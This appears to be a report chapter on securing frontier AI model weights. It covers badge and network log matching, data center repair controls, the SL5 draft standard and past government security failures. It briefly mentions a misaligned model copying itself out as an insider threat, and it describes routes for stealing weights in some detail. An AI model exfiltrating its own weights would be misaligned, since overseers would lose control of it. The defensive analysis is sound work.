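Another study used real badge records but reported neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. In *Physical Access Log Analysis*, Poh, Lee and colleagues grouped the staff of a company with more than 5,000 employees by job and habits, and gave each person a daily risk score. Most of the researchers worked for a security company. They describe three high scores from one day in July 2018. One belonged to a temporary pass that several visitors had shared and that opened a highly restricted area. The other two belonged to an employee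 who kept unusual hours and one who came in on days off.

According to the published account, none of the three was a thief. The shared pass was still a weakness, and the company tightened its rules on temporary passes. A developer that checks its own badge data could reasonably expect to find and fix several careless practices for every insider it catches.

Flynt's test had no badge records, but it shows a risk in letting AI models do the matching. In one scenario, an insider tricked a colleague over the phone and then signed in to the colleague's account. All ten models detected the connection, but eight treated the colleague as a suspect, and only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified him as the victim. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. Anthropic asks its insider-risk investigators to use Claude to speed up their analysis, so such mistakes could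 affect real investigations.

### Do the common datasets include badges?

Badge records and network logs mostly can't be combined to catch insiders. Researchers usually test insider detection on the CERT dataset, which has no badge records. Flynt describes its synthetic records as covering email, file access, web traffic, sign-ins and devices. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Unified Host and Network Data Set* covers network connections and events on computers. Good results on either dataset therefore don't show whether a method works with badge records.

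High scores on CERT may not mean much for networks either. *Chimera* (2025) criticizes public datasets for being generally synthetic and lacking details that real companies record, such as network traffic. Flynt reports that existing methods averaged 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on *Chimera*'s simulated data, on a scale where 1 means no missed insiders and no false accusations.

The clearest exception is Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *IEEE VAST 2009 Challenge*, which supplied badge and network records from a fictional embassy and asked contestants to identify an employee who was leaking information. *VAST 2009 challenge* (2009), a summary of the contest, reports 49 entries from 30 teams across all the puzzles. The contestants knew that there was a leaker, so they didn't have to decide whether an odd pattern meant anything.

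Companies have good reason not to publish real combined records, because these would show where named people were and what they read. AI developers may have better figures of their own. OpenAI, for example, asks its insider-threat engineer to write detection rules and measure how well they work.

### Who may look at the combined records?

The law generally lets employers keep both badge records and network logs, but it limits how they use them. US employers can usually monitor their own systems, but some states require them to tell staff. New York, for example, requires employers that monitor phone, email or internet use to notify new employees in writing. California's consumer privacy law has covered employees since 2023, so staff there can ask what personal information a large employer holds about them, with some exceptions.

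European law is stricter. An employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, may collect only what the purpose requires, and often has to assess the risks before starting. If it collected badge records to control doors and now wants to use them to look for theft, it has to justify the new purpose. German works councils, which employees elect, also have a say over technology that can monitor staff. A developer with offices in San Francisco and Munich might not be able to use the same monitoring rules in both.

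Even where matching is legal, the combined file is sensitive. A manager could use it to check attendance or to find out who had lunch with a union organizer. A foreign intelligence service could use it to learn when each researcher is alone in the building.

Security teams usually address this worry with case-based access. An investigator opens a case and gives a reason, and if the legal department approves, the investigator can see one person's records for a limited period. The system records every search, and an auditor from outside the security department reviews the searches. The auditor's independence matters most when the person under investigation has criticized the security department.

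This safeguard limits only what people see, because automated rules still have to process everyone's records. A company can go further by hiding the employee's name until a second person agrees that an alert needs follow-up. It can also delete matched records after a few months and forbid their use in performance reviews. Some alerts can't wait for a second person's approval. If a dismissed employee has just entered the building, the guard needs a name and photograph immediately, and the second person can review the alert the next morning.

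### Could monitoring deter staff from raising safety concerns?

An employee who is preparing a safety complaint can look a lot like a thief. Both may read documents outside their own project, save copies, stay late and contact outsiders. The employee knows that an investigator might not be able to tell the two apart from the records alone.

Combined records also make anonymity harder to keep. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns about risks. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, required large developers to offer one internally. But if a complaint arrives at 9:40 p.m. and the badge records show four people on the floor, the company could narrow the likely senders to those four.

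However, a developer already holds both sets of records, and a determined manager could compare them by hand without leaving much trace. A formal system that logs each search might protect critics better than leaving such searches informal. It would also protect the model weights, something many of the same critics want.

It is much harder to establish how many employees stay quiet because of monitoring. The Reuters account of OpenAI employees raising security concerns suggests that monitoring did not silence everyone, but employees who kept quiet would not appear in it. Without better evidence, it seems wise to assume that some do stay quiet and to design monitoring with that in mind.

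The most useful protection is probably a reporting channel that neither security team can monitor. The developer could host it outside the company network, so that neither team has a record of who used it. It could also require a lawyer from outside the security department to approve any search that involves someone who has recently raised a concern. The lawyer would need to know who those people are, so this works only for employees who complained under their own names. A thief could also file a complaint to avoid scrutiny, so the rule should require approval for these searches rather than prohibit them.

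### Does any of this need a merged team?

Microsoft's badge record has only five fields, and the physical security team can export it without reporting to the CISO. Security Management recommends that the two teams agree on which signals to share and review them together. It doesn't call for either team to replace its system.

| Task | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Linking cards to accounts | A shared data feed and someone to maintain the list |
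| Alerts for entry after dismissal | Badge and personnel feeds |
| Checking a suspicious sign-in at 2 a.m. | An agreement that a guard will go to the desk and look |
| Suspending a badge and an account together | One person on duty with authority over both |
| Installing turnstiles or exit readers | Money, usually from the physical team's budget |

The fourth task needs authority, which a company can give to a duty officer while keeping the two teams separate. Without that authority, better matching only lets an analyst learn sooner about something they can't stop.

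A single leader would help most with the last task. Turnstiles would prevent many of the false alerts about sign-ins with no matching badge entry, but the physical team would pay for them while the cyber analysts got most of that benefit. Two separate leaders could agree to split the cost, and a chief executive could decide if they didn't. The decision would still be easier for one person who managed both budgets and was accountable for the false alerts.

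## Who guards the computers when another company runs the building?

The building's operator usually guards the computers and keeps the badge records. A developer has to get those records from the operator before it can compare them with its own network logs.

### Four ways to house a model

A developer can rent capacity from a cloud provider such as Amazon, which owns the building and the machines. It can put its own machines in a shared data center, where a landlord supplies space, power and cooling to several customers. It can also take a whole site and either pay a partner to run it or run it itself, as Google does for many of its models.

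Anthropic uses or plans to use several of these arrangements at once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer its Claude models through their clouds. In a job posting titled *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)*, Anthropic seeks someone to manage physical security at "owned sites and colocation partners" (colocation is the industry's word for shared data centers). Another posting, *Lead, Data Center Security Delivery (Construction to Operations)*, describes several campuses that Anthropic is building and will hand over to an "operating partner". So a developer that builds its own data center may still have another company run it.

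The table shows the usual division of control, though contracts differ.

| | Rented cloud | Shared data center | Dedicated site run by a partner | Site run by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Cloud provider | Landlord | Partner | Developer |
| Cage or server hall | Cloud provider | Developer decides who enters, but the landlord can usually get in | Partner, working from a list the developer approves | Developer |
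| Server's maintenance functions | Cloud provider | Developer | Developer or partner | Developer |
| Encryption keys | Developer, often through the provider's key service | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Weights in use | Developer's software on the provider's machines | Developer | Developer, on machines the partner's staff can touch | Developer |

The developer usually controls the encryption keys, but once a server has decrypted the weights, control of the server's maintenance functions matters more. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that the small computer that runs those functions can install firmware and change how the server starts, independently of the main operating system. In a rented cloud, the provider controls both this computer and physical access to the room.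 Some providers reduce the risk by designing their servers to keep their own staff out of customers' workloads, but customers have to take much of the design on trust.

### What contracts and audits leave out

A contract can require the operator to staff the gate, vet its employees and report break-ins, but it is harder to cover everyone who touches the machines. The operator may hire a repair firm, which may hire a freelancer, and the developer's terms apply to the freelancer only if each company copies them into the next contract. A long reporting deadline is also a risk. If the operator has three days to report an incident, the developer could run its best model for those three days on a server that a stranger has opened.

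Audits assess a provider's controls after the fact. A SOC 2 report, which many US customers ask their suppliers for, is an accountant's opinion of those controls, often over several past months. It might show that guards checked badges on a sample of visits, but it wouldn't show who stood behind a particular server last night.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares SOC 2 and other widely used standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models, and concludes that the standards were not designed for such sites. One gap concerns checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during training so they can recover from a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. The paper covers only sites with one owner and one tenant, so it leaves out the extra problems of having a landlord.

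NIST is writing guidance specifically for AI data centers, but it has divided the work much as companies divide their security teams. Guo and Tomlinson cover the computing environment and leave the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. That may be a sensible way to organize the drafting, but an operator will need both documents even for a routine server repair.

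They also describe a "trust dilemma" among the users of a shared data center, the owners of the models and the operator. The operator has to protect its tenants and also protect itself from them, which limits how much any one tenant can demand. For example, it can't give one developer all the camera footage from a corridor that a competitor's engineers also use.

### Is a cloud technician an insider?

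In November 2025, a dispute about Anthropic's cloud providers depended on the meaning of "insider". In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety commitments, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. But it excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the model weights.

Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Claude's weights were in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. With a senior executive's approval, a team at one of those companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and extract the weights. Anthropic had promised to stop corporate spies, which might include such a team.

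Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, replied that the company applied the same security standard in the cloud as everywhere else. Another Anthropic employee said the scenario was outside the policy's scope because people with authorized access at a partner company are insiders too. Habryka estimated that this reading would count 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to weights, but admitted not knowing why the policy referred to the systems rather than the weights themselves.

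The theft that Habryka described is unlikely, because a cloud company that stole from a customer would risk prosecution and losing many other customers. Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and even that seems high.

The definition of an insider matters more for ordinary staff. If a cloud technician is an insider, someone should notice when the technician is in debt or under pressure from a foreign government, but Anthropic's insider-risk team can't interview Amazon's employees or read their messages. If the technician is an outsider, the developer has to protect the weights from a person with a valid badge and a reason to be there. Either way, the developer depends heavily on the cloud company's own insider-risk program.

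### A failed server and the drive inside it

Hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so repairs are routine. If a server running a frontier model fails at a partner's site, the partner might call a repair firm, whose technician replaces a faulty part and takes away a dead drive. A thief could use such a visit as cover, because nobody is surprised to see a technician open a server.

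The developer can make this harder by requiring each physical act to match a digital record.

| Stage | Physical act | Record it should match | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The server stops work and leaves the network | An automatic fault report | Someone invented the fault |
| Entry | The technician opens the cage | A work order naming the person, the machine and the time | Nobody requested the visit |
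| Opening | A sensor registers that the server's lid is off | The same work order | The technician opened the wrong machine |
| Replacement | A new part goes in | The supplier's record of its serial number | Someone substituted the part |
| Restart | The server reports what it is running | A list of approved firmware and settings | Someone altered the firmware |
| Disposal | The drive goes into a shredder | The serial number recorded before the repair | The drive left the building intact |

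The work order connects the badge system to the computers. If the cage opens only for a technician with a valid badge and a current work order, access ends when the job does. An employee of the partner could still write a false order, so the fault report behind it should come from monitoring software that the employee can't edit.

Under two-person control, a second person accompanies the technician. The rule works better if that person has a different employer, because two employees of the same repair firm share a boss. The second person also has to know what a normal repair looks like and pay attention, because a guard can formally comply with the rule while looking at a phone for the whole visit.

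The lid sensor shows that someone opened the case, but not what they did inside. It also doesn't detect a device plugged into a port on the back.

Attestation is a cryptographic check of what a machine is running. When the server starts, it takes each piece of startup software and computes a hash, a short code that changes if the software changes. A security chip signs the hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. A computer under the developer's control then checks the signature and compares the hashes with its approved list. It releases the keys that decrypt the weights only if the hashes match. If a technician had installed altered firmware, the server would still work, but it would not receive the keys to decrypt the weights. But attestation may miss added hardware that leaves the software unchanged, such as a probe on the wires between two chips.

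A thief gets nothing useful from a dead drive if it held only encrypted data and the key is stored elsewhere. But software can't wipe a drive that no longer responds to commands, so the safe course is to shred it. Someone also has to compare serial numbers before the drive is shredded, or the technician could shred a spare and keep the original.

### Anthropic's plan to enforce the steps

Anthropic's *Data Center Security Engineer*, an advertisement copied on a job board, seeks an engineer to link attestation, physical access systems, credentials and suppliers' custody records. The aim is that "a machine cannot clear a gate on operator assertion alone". A gate is an approval step, such as the one for returning a repaired server to service.

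According to the same advertisement, many of Anthropic's written security rules today "depend on procedural compliance rather than technical enforcement". People are supposed to follow the steps, but the systems don't always stop people who skip them. The new engineer would automate network isolation, tie physical access to work orders and connect the lid sensors wherever staff now do these things by hand.

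Anthropic's own job posting for a *Supply Chain Security & Assurance Lead* describes the same team, Data Center Security Engineering, in matching words. The team is responsible for Anthropic-operated infrastructure "from the physical facility up to the booted node" (a node is a single server). Its work includes both guards and firmware, so Anthropic has joined physical and cyber security more closely in its data centers than its office security jobs suggest.

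This leaves a divide between security and operations. Data Center Operations and outside site operators do the repairs. According to another Anthropic posting, a hardware operations lead in a separate infrastructure organization is accountable for moving, installing and maintaining the machines. That person will want a failed server back in service quickly, and each security check delays that. Anthropic evidently expects some resistance, since it asks the security engineer to avoid "friction that gets routed around".

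### What would the SL5 standard require?

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out stricter rules for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. NIST (2026) put the draft on the agenda of a workshop on AI data center security, along with RAND's work on a standard for SL3.

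The draft assumes RAND's strongest class of attacker, with skills well ahead of anything public. Its main use case is a developer close to automating AI research. Such a developer's models may be worth more for its own research than for sale to customers, so rival states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage them. The draft also treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but leaves specific defenses against it to later versions.

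The weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single facility and on a network with no outside connections. Hardware would cap how fast data could leave each enclave. The draft doesn't set the cap, but at 100 kilobits per second, for example, stealing a two-terabyte model would take about five years. That limit would also let out only about 3,000 tokens of plain text a second, too few for a popular product. Staff would have to carry anything larger between buildings on encrypted drives, so transfers that normally run over cables would depend on guards and couriers.

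The personnel rules assign every position one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected area, called a Red Zone, without an escort, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Vendors would need a continuous escort from someone at the highest level. On a strict reading, the outside technician in the repair example would need two cleared companions. If a site had 24 one-hour repairs a day and handled each separately, escorting would take 48 hours of cleared staff time, or six eight-hour shifts.

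The draft takes much of this from US government practice, especially the rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets.

| US source | Use in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|
| ICD 705, on building rooms for intelligence secrets | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling; soundproofing; no windows unless safety codes require them; alarm response within 5 or 15 minutes |
| TEMPEST rules, on stray electronic signals | Radio shielding and filtered power |
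| CNSSI 7003, on protecting cables | Hardened conduit with alarms, even for encrypted traffic |
| SF-86, the background form for security clearances | A private version that uses only sources a company may lawfully consult |
| The National Security Agency's "Rule of Two" | Two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites |

The machine requirements would improve on the attestation described earlier. AI chips would check one another's identity without trusting the server they sit in, and would resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. Today's products don't meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Manufacturers therefore don't promise protection against a dishonest technician with tools.

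### Who signs off on an SL5 site?

A government official must approve an intelligence agency's secure room. The draft instead gives that job to a chief security officer (CSO) or a site security manager. It doesn't specify whether the CSO should oversee all security or only physical security, or whether the site manager should work for the developer or the operator, so an operator's employee could end up certifying the operator's own building. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification as an open question. Self-certification is probably worth less than outside approval, because the person signing will usually work for a company that wants the chips switched on.

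The draft is clearer about suppliers. Main contractors would have to pass security requirements on to their subcontractors, which in theory would cover the freelance technician. Two people would have to approve operations on the weights, including at least one custodian at the highest sensitivity level. An insider-risk program would coordinate information security, personnel security, physical security, legal and HR, but the draft doesn't name an executive to run it.

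The way the task force worked shows a sign of the divide between physical and cyber security. Thiergart and colleagues call physical security the foundation for all the other protections, but the five technical working groups dealt with machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's CISO and Anthropic's deputy CISO, but nobody whose title identifies them as a head of physical security. Physical specialists may still have contributed, since the list was unfinished and data center operators took part.

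### Would SL5 slow research too much?

Some of the best objections to the standard come from its lead author. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft's date, Thiergart (2025) warned that US clearance procedures were too slow for the AI industry and that the usual government compartments would make researchers far less productive. Thiergart also said that engineers would refuse to move to remote data centers in the desert, and that it was an open question whether a developer could serve a model to users at all under SL5.

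The draft answers several of these points. It replaces government clearances with private vetting and lets offices in cities such as San Francisco join the protected network. AI-generated experiments could run outside the Weight Enclaves under looser rules. The task force also doesn't expect developers to work this way immediately, but wants them to prepare now so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

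These answers are only partly convincing. An engineer who avoided the desert would still have to work in a windowless room without wireless devices. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, and all code there would need to be tested and cryptographically signed before use. Training one model across several distant data centers might become infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues also concede that private vetting may be too weak against a state, in which case the slow government procedures could return.

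IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* responds to concerns about cost by arguing that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and that some features can't be left until later. This is a good argument for shielding and thick walls, which are expensive to add later, but it is less persuasive for rules that take up researchers' time every day, however early the developer adopts them. The draft doesn't estimate the construction costs or the time researchers would lose. Anthropic's prototype of an isolated system was partly an attempt to measure that lost time.

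### Before the building is finished

A data center can be compromised before it has any computers in it. Hundreds of workers from many firms come and go while the walls are open and the permanent cameras and card readers are not yet working. The Australian officers who bugged East Timor's cabinet room used a renovation as their cover, and a new building gives an intruder even more places to hide a device.

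Anthropic wants its construction lead to arrange temporary security, vet contractors, control their access and protect equipment as it arrives. At each milestone, the lead would test the security systems and give or withhold approval. Before handover, the lead would also get evidence, not just assurances, that the operating partner has its guards, procedures and monitoring in place.

Responsibility passes to the regional operations lead at handover. This is risky because each side can assume that the other has changed the installers' passwords or canceled the builders' badges. Anthropic addresses this with a turnover package that includes credentials, test records, and a list of unfinished work and remaining risks.

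It is less clear how much power the construction lead would have. According to the advertisement, the lead would have authority to withhold security approval, but the employer also wants someone who will "shape decisions rather than block them". Idle AI chips are very expensive, and the advertisement doesn't make clear whether withholding approval would keep them switched off if they were ready before the guards were.

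### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

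The reports agree on the main facts but differ on how the Bahrain site was damaged. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, says drones or missiles struck all three sites. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris. Amazon's own statement, quoted in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), describes only the two Emirati sites as "directly struck". Amazon had the best access to the buildings, so its account is probably the most reliable on this point.

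Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline, and The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 services were disrupted. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

The link to frontier AI is weaker. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military ran an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, and that the military didn't disclose whether the strikes affected it. These accounts don't show whether any of the three buildings held Claude's weights.

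Guards and the CISO can do little to stop a drone strike, but both have work to do afterward. A strike can open a hole in the wall and cut power to the badge readers and cameras. Firefighters and salvage crews then enter without work orders, as they should. The drives may still be readable even if they are wet or broken. If the developer encrypted them and kept the keys elsewhere, it can worry less about who picks them up.

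### Who would order the weights erased?

If an attacker might seize a site, the developer could try to move the weights or erase them. Moving them could be slow, because the cap on outbound data that keeps a thief from sending the weights out also applies to the developer. Under the SL5 draft, staff would have to carry the encrypted drives out by hand, and soldiers or protesters might have blocked the road.

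Erasing is much faster if the stored weights are encrypted, since destroying every copy of the key makes them useless. The developer must also cut power to the servers or clear their memory, where the weights are unencrypted. Erasing the weights in response to a false alarm could destroy weeks of training if the site held the only copy of a checkpoint. A saboteur who could trigger the alarm could cause the same loss without breaking in.

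The knowledge needed to decide whether to erase the model weights is spread across several people. The operator's guards are likely to see the danger first, the developer's cyber team can destroy the encryption keys, and the research leaders know what the loss would cost. In two Anthropic job postings, the regional operations lead handles physical security incidents and an engineer plans emergency changes of encryption keys. Neither posting specifies who may order the weights erased.

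The SL5 draft doesn't assign that decision either. It suggests that chips might erase sensitive data automatically when they detect tampering, which could help if someone opens a server but not while an armed group is still at the gate. Its two-person rule for weight operations guards against a rogue employee, but it could delay action until it is too late if one of the two is asleep or has evacuated. In guidance on two-person approval that the draft reproduces, NIST asks organizations to consider that risk when public safety requires an immediate response.

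A developer could make the order easier to give by keeping a second copy of every important checkpoint at another site. Acting on the guard's warning would then risk less, but the second site would need the same protection as the first.

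## What have official investigations of divided security organizations found?

Official investigators have often blamed divided responsibility for part of a serious security failure, but seldom for most of it. Four well-documented US cases also involved guards who mishandled alarms, managers who left equipment unlocked and colleagues who kept quiet. None of the organizations divided security quite the way AI developers do, with one team protecting buildings and another protecting networks. The reports are still useful because government investigators could question the people involved and find out who knew what. AI developers have published much less about their own failures.

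### Guards and cameras at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. Its security budget for 2012 was about $150 million. Early on July 28 that year, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reported that "completely different organizations" managed the security equipment and the guards who relied on it. One contractor operated the site and maintained its alarms, sensors and cameras, while another supplied the guards under a separate federal contract. The divide was within physical security, and both contractors worked for the National Nuclear Security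 Administration (NNSA).

A fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been out of service for about six months. A feature of another device, which would probably have revealed them as soon as they entered the security zone, was also broken. Nobody knew for how long, because the staff who tested the device checked only that it was sending a signal.

The guards also made many mistakes. Alarms went off immediately, but one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another broke the rules by checking the area with a movable camera, and missed the activists even though they were on the screen. Officers heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was a maintenance crew. The first officer to arrive took a phone call in the patrol car and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender.

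Some of the information that the guards needed was available elsewhere on the site.

| Information | Who had it | Who needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Which cameras were broken | Contractor and federal officials, in a daily report | Officers starting a shift, who often found out only when they tried to use a camera |
| When maintenance crews would work at night | The shift superintendent's office | Officers on post, who said crews often arrived unannounced |
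| Problems with the design of new security equipment | The guard contractor | The operator's project manager, who put off many of the fixes |
| The right size for gun ports in 90 concrete barriers | The guard contractor | The operator, which built them too small for the guards' gun sights |

The gun port example comes from a 2006 inspection, six years before the break-in, so the two contractors had been failing to share information for some time.

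Investigators concluded that the split "appeared to have led to conflicting priorities". The handling of broken equipment suggests how this happened. The operator could leave a failed camera broken as long as an officer went to look whenever an alarm sounded. The operator's repair backlog therefore created work for the guard contractor, which had just cut its patrols to save money. A manager responsible for both repairs and guards would have had more reason to compare the cost of a repair with the cost of the extra patrols.

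But a simpler change, rating the cameras "critical", might have helped as much as combining the contracts. Y-12 had rated them one step lower, which allowed slow repairs, while Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, rated its cameras critical. Y-12 changed its rating within 24 hours of the break-in, without reorganizing. Combining the contracts also would not have prevented an officer from missing the three intruders on a screen.

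Federal officials had seen the backlog grow. They told investigators that under NNSA's system of contractor self-assessment, they couldn't intervene as long as the contractor had a substitute measure in place. One said officials had been told not to evaluate "how" the contractors did their work.

An earlier incident at Y-12 more closely resembles the divide at AI developers. An employee of a neighboring laboratory brought an unclassified laptop into a restricted area without following the entry rules. The cyber security staff then failed to secure the laptop properly, and six days passed before anyone reported the incident. Inspectors found that people might have brought in as many as 37 other laptops improperly. A clear division of duties was of little help, because the physical controls failed at the entrance and the cyber staff then made the problem worse.

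### After the guards changed bosses

Within about a month of the break-in, NNSA put the guard contract under the site operator. It had also asked the operator to explain why it should not lose its own contract.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a trial of merging, and it began badly. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, 2012, a federal inspector found a copy of the next day's security knowledge test in a guard official's patrol car. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that the inspectors eventually suspended testing to rewrite the test. Someone had emailed it for comment without instructions to keep it secret. The office again saw problems with NNSA's contractor governance system.

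The leaked test isn't fair evidence against the merger, which was only weeks old. Inspectors had already heard in 2004 of improper conduct in guard tests at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s, and a new contract was unlikely to change that habit in a month.

The DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) recalled that in 2004 it had recommended a framework for integrating personnel security and access control across the department. NNSA planned to follow this recommendation at Y-12 with a system called Argus. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes the 2015 audit's finding that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without meeting NNSA's requirement to integrate its security and access control systems. The project's own managers and outside consultants thought it needed "extensive reengineering".

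Putting the guards and the equipment at Y-12 under one contractor did not by itself connect the systems. It may have helped in other ways. The best test would be whether guards now learn about broken cameras at the start of a shift, since the merger was most likely to improve that. Any drop in intrusions would be hard to credit to the merger, because the site also repaired equipment, added barriers and reduced false alarms at about the same time.

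### An unlocked rack at Los Alamos

In 2006, a subcontractor's employee removed classified material from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. She was scanning documents in a "vault-type room", a secure room where staff store and work on classified material. On July 27, she printed classified pages and copied data to a USB drive. SC Media's *Los Alamos breach to cost University of California $2.8 million* reports that she took them home in a backpack to catch up on work. Police found the material in October during a drug raid aimed at someone else who lived in her home.

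The laboratory had known about the weakness for years. After an earlier loss in 1999, the energy secretary ordered the laboratory to make it physically impossible to move classified data to unclassified devices. Some offices sealed their computer ports with tamper-evident tape or disabled them in software, but nobody had blocked the ports in this room. In March and April 2006, staff who configured such computers discussed the problem in emails copied to NNSA's local office. One called it a "simple matter to plug some recording device into one of these open ports".

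The laboratory had also acquired racks with locks after a security incident in 2002. Managers later decided that racks inside vaults didn't need locking, partly because the rooms were already secure. But the woman with the USB drive was allowed to be in the room. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* concluded that locked racks would most likely have prevented the removal of the electronic files.

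This was an asset seam, because people relied on the protection of the room and neglected to secure the machine itself. The published report is heavily redacted and doesn't establish whether separate offices handled the ports and the searches at the door, so the case is only weak evidence against dividing those duties.

It is stronger evidence against giving one person too much authority. Each classified computer system had a security officer who was supposed to make sure its administrators followed the rules, but in many cases the same person did both jobs. When about 80 percent of the laboratory's organizations had reported, 62 percent of the people identified could have been supervising their own work. In the scanning room, one such person had let the woman and her co-workers reach into the racks to reset machines.

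The officer who should have caught this was responsible for a network spread over 22 square miles with about 150 active users, rarely visited the room, and didn't know about the scanning project. Merging two teams doesn't require anyone to approve their own work, but a company that merges them to save money may be tempted to have the same person do the work and check it.

### Who was to blame at Los Alamos?

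Two official bodies gave different weight to the individual and the organization. The DOE Office of Inspector General called human failure, "whether willful or not", the key component. NNSA (2007) was harsher on the organization and fined the University of California $3 million, slightly more than SC Media's headline figure. The university had run the laboratory until shortly before the theft.

In the notice, NNSA faulted the university for having no physical checks or escorts to stop people from taking material out of the vault-type room. According to The UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper, NNSA also rejected the defense that an individual subcontractor had exploited the weaknesses. NNSA has the better argument for anyone designing a security organization, because a company can change its locks and searches but can't rely on every contractor to follow the rules.

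The timing made it harder to assign blame. The old operator had left the ports open, and a new operator took over on June 1, eight weeks before the woman took the files. The new operator had identified cyber security as a "preexisting condition" that it lacked the resources to fix in the short run. An AI developer could face the same problem when a builder hands over a data center.

The Department of Energy (2007) ordered the new operator of Los Alamos National Laboratory to correct the laboratory's failings, with penalties of up to $100,000 per violation per day. Government Technology reports that the required fixes covered both physical protection and cyber security, and that NNSA proposed a separate $300,000 fine for the new operator. The laboratory's managers said they had secured nearly all the vulnerable ports and ordered every classified rack locked. In a letter to staff, the director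 banned memory sticks from some areas and announced more frequent searches by the guard force. Guards could easily miss a flash drive in a backpack search that might well turn up hundreds of pages.

It is hard to tell how well these measures worked. The laboratory went from 142 secure rooms for classified data to 114, according to *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a summary by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Fewer rooms should be easier to check. But in a longer review that June, also titled *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), GAO auditors doubted that the improvements would last, partly because the actions under the order were due to end that December.

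The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Evaluations Reports* lists the government's February 2008 follow-up review only as a classified title. In the subtitle of *Information Security* (October 2009), GAO was still calling for action to protect the laboratory's classified network.

A 2005 finding from Los Alamos is probably the most relevant to a technology company. Inspectors found that more than 40 percent of a sample of 305 departing employees had not followed the procedures for leaving. As a result, the badge office and the custodians of classified documents often didn't hear about departures in time. The inspectors could not be sure that those employees had returned their badges or lost their clearances promptly.

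### A CIA network that nobody had to secure

In spring 2016, a CIA employee stole data, including hacking tools, from the network where the agency developed them. The employee took at least 180 gigabytes, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. The CIA found out about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal investigation, concluded that if the thief had quietly given the data to a foreign state, the agency might still not have known.

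The main divide at the CIA was between the ordinary office network and "mission" systems. A central organization ran the office network and monitored what users did on it. Operational units ran their own mission systems, often for good reasons such as speed, and largely decided for themselves how to secure them. On the hacking-tools network, users shared administrator passwords and could see old data indefinitely, and the network had no effective controls on removable drives. It had been certified and met every agency requirement at the time.

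Of these investigations, the task force's made the clearest case for a single authority. It found that the agency had failed to give any one officer the power to keep all its information systems secure, and "because no one had that ability, no one was accountable". The officer it had in mind would oversee information systems rather than physical security, so the finding supports giving a CISO authority over both research and office systems more strongly than it supports putting physical security under the same person.

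Like the CIA, the Energy Department has had this trouble. In July 2006, its Office of Inspector General reported on a hacker who stole the names and Social Security numbers of 1,502 people working at an NNSA office. About ten months passed before anyone properly notified them. Senior officials were confused about who had authority over the response, and the divided structure of NNSA and the department complicated the response further.

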